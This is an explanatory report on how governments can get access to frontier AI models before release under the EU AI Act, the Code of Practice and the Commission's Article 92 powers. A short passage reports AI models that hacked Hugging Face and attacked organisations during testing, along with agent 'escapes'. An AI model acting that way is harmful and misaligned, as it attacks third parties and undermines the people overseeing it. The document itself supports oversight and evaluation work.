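# Government access to frontier AI models before release, where the EU AI Act does not require it

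## What pre-release access means and why governments want it

Pre-release access is a public authority's ability to use or inspect an AI model before its developer offers it to customers. The question arises mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of these models to test them, manage their risks and report to the European Commission, but does not require them to submit a model to a public authority before release. Governments that have tested models early have so far needed the developer's consent.

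On 7 April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a strong ability to find and exploit flaws in software, but did not put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the company gave access to eleven companies and foundations at launch, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, also tested the model and published its findings. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that EU authorities had no access, although the Commission had by then held four or five meetings with Anthropic, and that the Commission's spokesman would not speculate on whether access would follow. An EU agency began testing a later version only in September.

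### From training run to general release

"Release" sounds like a single day. A frontier model in fact passes through several stages, and some of them overlap.

During training, the developer runs large amounts of data through the model and adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its output. At this stage, an authority can ask how big the training run is and what the developer expects from it, and can perhaps try an intermediate version, but nobody yet knows what the finished model will be able to do.

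Employees then use the model internally for code and research while their colleagues test it for dangers. This is a natural time for a government test, because the model is nearly final and no outsider has it. But things can already go wrong at this stage, so a government that looks at a model only in the week before launch will miss the risks of internal use. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during testing (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies do report such incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic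 sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

In a limited release, the developer supplies the model to selected partners. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview this way from the day it was announced, with a price list and delivery through the large cloud platforms, and later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. An authority may well want to see a model before a limited release, since each partner is another place from which a dangerous capability could leak. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to draw up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they share a model with other trusted partners.

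General release opens the model to any customer, normally with safeguards. These are training that makes the model refuse certain requests, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model. Anthropic built the Fable line to release such capabilities more broadly, with safeguards that block or limit it in risky areas, and keeps Mythos for vetted organisations. One set of weights can therefore be in limited and general release at once, so a promise of access "before release" means little unless it specifies which release and which safeguards.

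The question of access also comes up again with each new version. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reported that the EU's testers got Mythos 5 but not its successor, Mythos 5.1. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that UK AISI had not received 5.1 either, although it had been among the first outside the United States to test the original.

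### What counts as access

Officials and companies use the word "access" for very different things. The most limited form is a briefing, in which company staff describe the model and answer questions. The Commission got that much from its spring meetings with Anthropic. A developer can go further and hand over its test results, its risk assessment and a description of its safeguards. A careful reader can find gaps in these documents, such as a danger nobody tested for, but cannot check the numbers. In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other groups argue that the AI Act as a whole has the same problem. Its most demanding obligations rest on what providers declare about themselves, they write, so the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations.

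Testing itself starts with using the model through an interface. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call this black-box access in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Evaluators send prompts and read the answers, and sometimes also the chain of thought (the reasoning the model writes out on the way to an answer), but they do not see the model's internals.

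How much testers learn depends heavily on whether the model's safeguards are on. A model that declines to write an attack program may lack the skill, or it may have the skill but be trained to refuse, and a tester often cannot tell which. Removing the refusals and turning off the classifiers lets the tester see whether the model has the skill. A government needs to test the model without safeguards to find out what it can do, and with them to find out how well they hold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American counterpart to UK AISI, frequently receives models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

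Testers can also inspect the model's workings. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, grey-box access covers some internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers all of them, including the activations (the signals inside the network as it processes a prompt), and lets testers fine-tune the model, or train it further, to see how its behaviour changes. Neither kind of access strictly requires the developer to send anyone a copy of the weights, because a controlled interface can offer some of the same tools. Source code shows how the developer built and runs the system, but reveals rather little about what the trained weights can do.

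Deeper access carries security risks. An evaluator with a safeguard-free model holds something a criminal would want, and detailed outputs can reveal a model's size and design. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and audit trails can contain most of the danger. When OpenAI offered the Commission its GPT-5.5 Cyber model in the spring, reporters asked how officials would keep it secure. The Decoder noted that the spokesman gave no specifics.

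The length of access matters as much as its depth. In the same taxonomy, it ranges from no access before release, through less than a week, to more than 20 working days. UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is enough time to run a prepared set of tests, but probably not to notice that a test has gone wrong, rebuild it and run it again.

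European officials also use "access" to mean permission to use a model, which has little to do with testing it. In a plan presented in July 2026, the Commission complains that non-European actors increasingly decide who may use the most advanced models with cybersecurity capabilities. ABC Color's *Bruselas quiere forzar a las tecnológicas a seguir sus reglas* (2026) reports that, under the plan, the Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency will draw up criteria by which companies are to open their models to EU institutions, businesses and operators of critical infrastructure. A power grid operator wants to use such a model to find holes in its own systems, while a public tester wants to know what others could do with it. One agreement can provide both kinds of access, but a government may get only one of them.

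### Why test before release

Part of the usual case for early testing is really an argument for better access. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators who have to wait for the commercial product face its guardrails, which hide the upper limit of the model's abilities, and its rate limits, which may leave them with too few runs for a reliable statistic. These are serious handicaps, but a developer could remove them the day after launch by giving the testers a special account. Only pre-release access gives testers time to examine the model before it launches.

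The simplest use of the time before release is to fix flaws. If testers find a prompt that gets past the classifiers, the developer can fix the problem before any customer can exploit it. If the same prompt is discovered after release, customers might exploit it before the developer has a fix.

Pre-release access also gives defenders warning. Anthropic claims that Mythos Preview found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a software's makers do not yet know about. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching such flaws rather than finding them, and that work involves people in many organisations. The head start this gives defenders is limited. In April, the law firm CMS reported fears that models with freely downloadable weights could match Mythos within six months (*Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic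 risk caused by AI models*).

A warning also has to be credible, and a developer that raises the alarm about its own product is also advertising it. CMS expected sceptics to call the claims about Mythos a publicity stunt, and Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* observes that governments thought they needed independent verification. UK AISI was well placed to provide it because it had run cyber tests on successive models since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, and the testers said they could not tell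 whether Mythos would break into a well-defended system. The result was still useful to small firms with old software, and the institute included advice on security updates, access controls and logging.

Early testing also gives developers results while they can still easily change their release plans. Before launch, a developer can delay release, restrict which customers get access or strengthen the safeguards at modest cost. Once thousands of businesses have built on a model, withdrawing it hurts both them and the developer, so justifying withdrawal takes stronger evidence. Anthropic's notices show that Mythos 5 went offline for its customers in 2026 and came back for a set of US organisations after the government approved it. Anthropic could withdraw the model because it ran on computers that the company or its cloud partners controlled.

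Once a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone can download a copy, run it on private machines and train the refusals out of it. Neither the developer nor a regulator can recall those copies, so testing can prevent harm from the model only if it happens before publication.

### The legal terms

The AI Act places its duties on the provider. A provider is anyone who develops a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, whether or not they charge for it, according to the definition reproduced by Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Anthropic and OpenAI are providers, but a bank that only buys access to their models is not. The duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

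A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that others can build into their own products. The definition, quoted in Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The heaviest duties apply to the subset of models with systemic risk, which have what the Act calls high-impact capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetical steps). The European Commission can designate other models on grounds such as tested capabilities or number of users. CMS saw little doubt that Mythos would qualify.

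The Act's closest legal equivalent to "release" is "placing on the market". *Article 3* defines this as first making a model available on the Union market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this covers models offered through downloads, cloud services or APIs, as well as some internal use, such as in processes essential to a service the company sells. It is less clear whether a preview for selected partners counts.

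### Who can compel and who can only ask

| Body | Part of | Role | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | European Commission | Supervises providers of general-purpose models | Yes, through the Commission's powers under the AI Act |
| ENISA | EU (cybersecurity agency) | Tests models for cyber risks | No |
| UK AISI | UK government | Tests models for a range of serious risks | No |
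| CAISI | US Department of Commerce | Tests models for national-security risks | No |

The AI Office's advantage is recent. The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, four months after the Mythos announcement. They allow it to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stan adds that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but this reading is open to dispute. Virkkunen described a cautious process in which the Commission always requests information first and may then investigate.

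ENISA does not enforce the AI Act, and it had to wait for Anthropic's agreement before testing Mythos 5. UK AISI has the longest record of hands-on testing, but the absence of Mythos 5.1 from its tests suggests that it cannot insist on access. By May 2026, CAISI had voluntary agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic and had completed more than 40 assessments. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that it still lacked permanent legal standing. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

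## What the AI Act requires of a provider before release

The AI Office is the only one of these four bodies backed by a law, so what it learns before a release depends mostly on what that law requires of providers. A company that plans a large enough training run may have to notify the Commission before the run starts, months before there is a model to test. It must then document the model, test it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents.

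### Which models fall under the strict rules

Most of these duties apply only to models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which carries the text of the law as of 27 July 2026, a model is in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. *Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, lists the criteria the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters (the model's weights), the quality or size of the training data and the amount of computation.

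In practice the first route comes down to arithmetic, because of the presumption at 10^25 operations, which the amendments of July 2026 left alone.

The computation threshold is a rough measure of capability, and it is becoming outdated. The independent experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice wrote in 2025 that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the strict rules. In a statement accompanying the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute hosts online, they cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. They urged the European Commission to use its power to update the threshold. Hundreds of notifications would leave the AI Office less time for the few models that could do serious damage. The threshold can also miss models because, on the Commission's reading, a company that reaches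 frontier capabilities with less computation need not notify anyone unless the Commission designates its model.

### Notification, with a worked example

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once its model has high-impact capabilities or it is known that it will. Recital 112, in the Act's explanatory preamble, justifies the early notice on the grounds that companies reserve computing power well in advance, so they can tell before training ends whether a model will pass the threshold. The Commission expects them to make an estimate before they start a large pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk data.

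Take a company that plans a language model with 200 billion active parameters and wants to train it on 15 trillion tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments into which software cuts the training text. Active parameters are the ones that take part in processing any given token, since many large models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the parameters should change. The total is

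6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 operations,

which is almost double the threshold.

The factor of six is an approximation, but it agrees with the Commission's figures. One of the reference models in its 2025 guidelines has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives its training computation as 7.5 × 10^22 operations, which matches six times the parameters times the tokens. Providers may also calculate the total from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran.

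Suppose the company approves its plan on 1 March, starts training on 1 April and trains at a steady pace for 90 days. The running total passes 10^25 after about 8.3 trillion tokens, on 20 May. The company has known since 1 March that the run will end far above the threshold, so its two weeks run out on 15 March, before training has begun. If the duty arose only when the total passed the threshold, the company would have until 3 June. The wording of Article 52 leaves a little room to argue that a plan is not yet knowledge, since runs fail and budgets shrink, but that argument looks weak when the planned total is almost twice the threshold and the company has already reserved the chips.

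Plans close to the threshold are harder to judge. With 100 billion active parameters and the same amount of text, the total is 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold. Suppose that halfway through the run the company decides to replace some of the remaining text with material from another model, and uses 1.5 × 10^24 operations to generate it. The European Commission counts this computation unless the synthetic data are publicly accessible, so the total rises to 1.05 × 10^25. The two weeks would then start on the day the company decided on the change.

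The notification must contain the information that shows the model meets the condition, which in this example can be little more than the calculation above. The provider can also argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, for instance because it performs worse than the most advanced models despite the amount of computation used. It generally cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission looks at the risk the model would pose without them. The strict duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and end only if it accepts them. If a provider does not notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it finds out about it.

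The AI Office gets little more than advance notice that a powerful model is coming. According to Recital 112, this notice lets the provider and the AI Office start talking early. It also says notice matters most for models the provider intends to release as open source, because the rules may be harder to enforce after publication.

A new product does not always require a new notification. The European Commission treats all versions that a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the provider sells a later version under a new name. Officials may need unpublished details of the training to tell whether a release is a new model. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission accepts that a product released today might still benefit from that transition period if it descends from one of those models.

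### Documents and a representative in the EU

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models of every size. They must draw up technical documentation covering training, testing and evaluation results, and keep it up to date. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, they provide it to the AI Office and national authorities "upon request". The documentation must therefore exist when the model is released, but the provider doesn't have to submit it unless one of these authorities has asked for it.

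Providers also have to give information to businesses that build the model into their products, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models with a free and open-source licence and public weights are exempt from the duty to inform those businesses and from the technical documentation duty, unless the model presents systemic risk. Article 53 also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission "as necessary" when it exercises its powers, but this wording is unlikely to create a duty to supply an unreleased model.

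Companies outside the EU, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, must also appoint an authorised representative in the Union by written mandate before release, according to Article 54 in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up the documentation and fulfilled its other obligations, and keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the mandate and tell the AI Office why. This gives the AI Office a contact within the EU and creates a private check on the paperwork, although the representative works for the company it is checking and the Act does not require it to examine the model itself.

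### Testing, risk reduction, incidents and security

The duties with the most bearing on safety are in Article 55, which covers only models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets out four of them:

- The provider evaluates the model with state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke dangerous behaviour.
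- It assesses and mitigates systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, its placing on the market or its use.
- It documents serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures.
- It protects the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattacks and theft.

The article does not specify when the evaluation must take place. The clearest statement on timing is in Recital 114 of the preamble, which refers to necessary evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Recitals help to interpret a law but do not create duties. Still, it is hard to see how a provider could mitigate the risks of placing a model on the market without testing it first.

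Recital 114 also leaves open who does the testing, allowing "internal or independent external testing" as appropriate. On the Act's wording alone, a company could therefore use only its own staff if it could show that this was adequate. Neither the article nor the recital mentions testing by a public authority.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short and uses broad terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns these into procedures and deadlines for companies that choose to sign it. Its safety and security chapter centres on one document that describes how the company manages risk in general and another that applies this to a particular model.

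The first is the Safety and Security Framework. In it, the company explains when it will run tests during development, which levels of capability it regards as dangerous and what protections it will put in place at each level. The company must also estimate when it will build a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far, which could help a government that wants to prepare. It also describes whether input from outsiders, "including governments", influences its decisions to develop or release a model, and if so by what process, but it is free to report that no government influences them.

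Signatories must have confirmed the Framework, meaning approved it internally, no later than four weeks after they notify the Commission and at least two weeks before the model reaches the market. The AI Office then receives an unredacted copy within five business days. In the example, a company that notifies on 15 March has until 12 April to confirm its Framework, and the AI Office has it about a week later, less than three weeks into the training run.

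The second document, the Model Report, is much closer to what a government tester would want to read. According to the chapter in the Future of Life Institute's copy, the company must justify in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. It must also provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, explain how it obtained them, and compare the model's risks with and without safeguards. For each relevant evaluation, the company includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. An expert can use these samples to see, for example, whether the model failed a hacking task because it lacked the skill or because a tool was broken.

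The AI Office may not receive the report until the day of release. Signatories must write it before they place the model on the market, but they need to give the Office access only "by the time" they do so.

A signatory may delay the full report by up to 15 business days if it sends an interim version without delay and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim report must include the company's reasons for proceeding and any information on material changes in the wider risk landscape, but it need not include the detailed test results. For a launch on 1 October, the full report could arrive on 22 October, after customers have been using the model for three weeks.

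A company that deliberately changes a model in a way that materially affects its capabilities also has to complete a new risk assessment and update the report before the changed version goes on the market. The AI Office gets the update within five business days of its confirmation, and the same 15-day delay is possible. A successor such as Mythos 5.1 could therefore reach customers before the AI Office has read what changed. Signatories also provide an updated report on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with some exceptions.

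Incident reports have the tightest deadlines. Signatories commit to reporting serious incidents throughout a model's life, including development before release. Once they learn that their model was involved, they have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. An attack like the one OpenAI's models carried out on Hugging Face would probably fall under the five-day rule. The AI Office may first learn what an unreleased model can do from such a report, after the incident has happened.

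### When outsiders have to test the model

The Code goes further than the Act on external testing. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own teams, test the model for each systemic risk. These risks always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

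One of two exceptions lets a signatory do without external evaluators if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have gone through the full risk assessment, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report, but models that were on the market before the Code appeared can also serve. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the dangerous capability in question, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk. This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model, but a new frontier model should rarely qualify because developers usually build one to score higher.

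The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and fails to appoint any. It must have started the search early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. The provision is sensible for a field with few experienced testers, but it also means that a shortage of evaluators does not prevent a release.

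An evaluator counts as independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or for its management, and if the company does not control its conclusions. It also needs expertise in the risk, suitable information security and, if it will see commercial secrets, a confidentiality agreement. A government institute could probably meet these conditions, and so could a private firm. The company chooses the evaluator and explains its choice in the Model Report. The Code does not make the AI Office one of the testers, and a company could satisfy this part of the Code by working with UK AISI without giving any EU body access to the model.

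The Code sets a higher standard for testing time and access than recent practice. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and testing methods, far longer than outside testers had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers should also get, "as appropriate", the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, its chain of thought, and technical signals such as its activations. But the 20 days are an example of adequate time, and "as appropriate" lets the company judge first how much access to give.

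Evaluators have to plan backwards from the launch. For a release on 1 October, 20 business days of testing must start by 3 September, and a public call for applicants lasting another 20 business days would have to open by 6 August. These dates leave no time for the company to choose among the applicants or fix what they find.

The AI Office can learn something from these tests indirectly, through the Model Report, where signatories include available reports from the external evaluators as far as confidentiality obligations allow. Signatories that used no external evaluator have to explain which exception applied.

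The Code gives outsiders somewhat more access after release. Signatories provide an "adequate number" of independent evaluators with free access to their most capable model on the market and to its version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can normally delay publication of findings for no more than 30 business days. These evaluators can find dangers that the company missed, but only after customers have the model.

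### Who has signed, and what signing changes

Commenting on the start of enforcement in August 2026, the European Commission said that most of the relevant providers had signed the Code and were implementing it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. Meta declined to sign in 2025, according to the headline of PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice*.

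Signing the Code changes how a provider proves that it complies, but not which duties apply. Article 55 binds a non-signatory such as Meta as much as a signatory such as Anthropic, if the company has a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A signatory can rely on the Code to show compliance, and the Commission then knows which documents to expect and when.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is surely right that signatories can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty. But it overstates this advantage by describing it as a presumption of conformity, under which regulators assume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. Article 55 grants such a presumption to providers that comply with a harmonised standard, a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. According to the Code's opening page, adherence to the Code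 "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission could accept that a company had followed every measure and still find that it had breached the Act.

A company that stays outside the code of practice must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. It could, for example, submit its safety policy, test results and an external audit, and show how these cover each of the four duties in Article 55. The Act sets no format for this submission and, more importantly for early access, no date.

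Articles 51 to 55 do not mention the Model Report, so a provider that has not signed the Code of Practice has no express duty to send one by launch. The European Commission has said it expects proactive reporting from all providers of models with systemic risk, whether or not they have signed. Providers have more reason to meet that expectation now that the Commission can impose fines, but it does not set a definite deadline. The AI Office therefore relies partly on a voluntary commitment for even the limited documents it receives by release day.

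### What the AI Office holds on release day

For a signatory that uses all the time the rules allow, the example runs as follows.

| Date | Event | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company approves the training plan | Nothing yet |
| 15 March | Notification deadline | The compute estimate and any arguments against classification |
| 12 April | Deadline for confirming the Framework | The Framework, within five business days |
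| 29 June | Pre-training ends | No new document |
| 3 September | Last day to start 20 business days of external tests | No new document |
| 1 October | Launch in the EU | The Model Report, or an interim version |
| 22 October | End of the permitted delay | The full Model Report, if the company delayed it |

The AI Office may know more than the table suggests. It holds what the European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues with providers, and it encourages them to cooperate informally while they are still training their models. A company that wants a smooth launch has good reason to show its test results early, but it largely decides how much to show unless the AI Office uses its formal powers.

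The launch date in the table also depends on when the model counts as placed on the market, which may be disputed. When a company first supplies a preview to selected partners, the Model Report is due with the preview if that counts as placing the model on the market, and otherwise not until general release.

No provision in Articles 51 to 55 and no measure in the Code gives the AI Office access to the model itself before release, and the AI Office does not have to approve the release. The Act is stricter with high-risk AI systems, such as certain software for recruitment or law enforcement. Before putting such a system on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, draw up a declaration of conformity, affix the CE mark and register the system in an EU database. In many cases the provider carries out the assessment itself, but it is still a formal condition for going on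 the market. The Act sets no such condition for general-purpose models, even when they present systemic risk.

Under the Code, the signatory decides whether to release a model. It sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, applies them with a safety margin and commits to releasing the model only if the result is satisfactory. The AI Office can disagree with the reasoning after reading the signatory's report, but the signatory does not have to wait for a response before release. To test the model, the AI Office has to use its enforcement powers and request access under Article 92.

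## How the Commission can demand access to a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model on two grounds, and the ground largely determines how quickly it can get access (European Commission, *Article 92*). The Office can evaluate a model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only after requesting information and finding the answers insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, without requesting information first, if the model is in the systemic-risk class.

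The Commission has held these powers since 2 August 2026. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls its technical compliance dialogues "a first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not sufficient. The Act also provides for a more formal structured dialogue, which the AI Office may open before it requests information, access or corrective measures. A provider cannot insist on a structured dialogue, but the Act does not limit how long one can last. A provider that keeps answering questions can therefore delay a formal demand for as long as the Office chooses to continue the dialogue.

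### What can set off an evaluation

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel may prompt the AI Office to act by sending it a "qualified alert". The panel may do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must describe the facts, give reasons and name the provider's point of contact. The panel does not have to prove the danger, so it could base an alert on published test results or an incident.

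A qualified alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, according to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a copy of the panel's rules. The panel has 60 members, so at least 31 must support an alert, and an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The panel held its first meeting shortly before the Commission began enforcing the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its members cannot demand access to a model themselves, but they can ask the Commission to request information from a provider if they show that they need it for their work.

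After an alert, the AI Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may then use its powers but doesn't have to, and it has no deadline for deciding.

The AI Office can also act without an alert. Businesses that build on a model can file a complaint against its provider, and a law firm's article on Mondaq describes such complaints as a possible basis for an inquiry. People who work with providers can report violations through a secure whistleblower tool. An employee's report may be the most likely trigger for an inquiry into an unreleased model, because customers and panel members will normally not have used it.

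### The request for information

The Commission's first formal step is usually a request for information under Article 91 of the AI Act. It can ask for the documentation that providers must keep under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The provider must supply the information. Its lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the reply is incomplete or misleading.

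Article 91 does not set the length of the deadline. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires the Commission to weigh the interests of everyone concerned, including the interest in a fast investigation. A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires, and the Commission then considers whether an extension would harm its inquiry.

A vague reply that arrives on time may cause a longer delay than a late one, because officials have to read it, work out what is missing and ask again. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission also sends a second request when a company does not reply at all, and can fine the company if that one goes unanswered too. The Act does not require the second request, so in a serious case the Commission could probably move to a fine after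 the first.

The AI Office has stronger investigative powers over some AI systems (finished products) than over the models inside them. When a company builds a product on its own model, the Office can inspect the company's premises and interview people, according to the article on Mondaq. Articles 90 to 93 do not give the Office these powers for general-purpose models. Until it gets access to a model, the Office relies on what the company writes about it.

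### The request for access

The AI Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation. It does not need the Board's approval, but the Act sets no time limit for the consultation, so member states that want a discussion could delay the evaluation.

The Commission then sends the provider a request that states its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline for giving access and the fines for refusing. A provider that wants to resist will focus on the reasons. In a compliance case, it can argue that its earlier answers were sufficient. It has fewer arguments in a systemic-risk case, because the Commission only has to explain which risk it is investigating. An alert from the panel would strengthen that explanation.

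The implementing regulation, which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out what the provider must hand over. The Commission must adopt a decision specifying the technical means, components and conditions of access. It can also set minimums for the model's response speed and request capacity, which would address the rate limits that often hamper outside testers.

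The Commission can ask for access to programming interfaces, source code, the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. This covers everything from black-box to white-box testing.

The access must still be appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation. If officials only want to know how often a model refuses dangerous requests, they will struggle to justify asking for the weights. The provider must also make sure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation. This should allow testers to demand a version without refusals or classifiers when they need to measure what the model can do, although the wording does not mention safeguards.

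The Commission can require the provider to switch off logging that would record the testers' activity. A company that can read the test questions could train its model to do well on them, or work out which danger worries the officials.

A March 2026 draft already contained many of these rules. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) reports that the draft included access to interfaces, source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, and all four are in the final text. The draft also had rules on independent experts and urgent measures. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that providers would have had to give access in a "timely and effective manner". The final version requires them to give access without undue delay and within the deadline in the Commission's decision,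 which is easier to enforce. The clearest concession to companies is in the rules on fines, where the minimum time to reply to the Commission's findings rose from 14 days to 21.

### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with the model's provider or any other provider in at least the past 12 months. Such links do not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would exclude many qualified evaluators, because private evaluators gain much of their experience testing models for developers. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026), Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models.

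The Commission normally publishes a call for experts and selects from the applicants. It can also keep a standing list from such a call, use a procurement procedure or directly appoint members of its scientific panel. The panel and the list are the quickest options, so setting up the list before an urgent case arises would save weeks. In June 2026, the AI Office invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). The workshop concerned evaluators whom companies hire under the Code of Practice, but this group will probably overlap with the experts the Commission selects.

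Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check their information security, and the expert must promise confidentiality. The provider can object to the choice of expert, giving reasons. The regulation does not require the Commission to suspend the evaluation while it considers an objection.

### Corrective measures and binding commitments

*Article 93* sets out what the European Commission can demand after an evaluation. The Commission can request that a provider comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the EU representative. It can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It can also request that the provider restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

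The first of these powers does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties to test models and reduce systemic risks. To make a company strengthen its safeguards, the Commission therefore depends mainly on the second power, which it can use only after an evaluation. If a provider delays access for that evaluation, it also delays when the Commission can require better safeguards.

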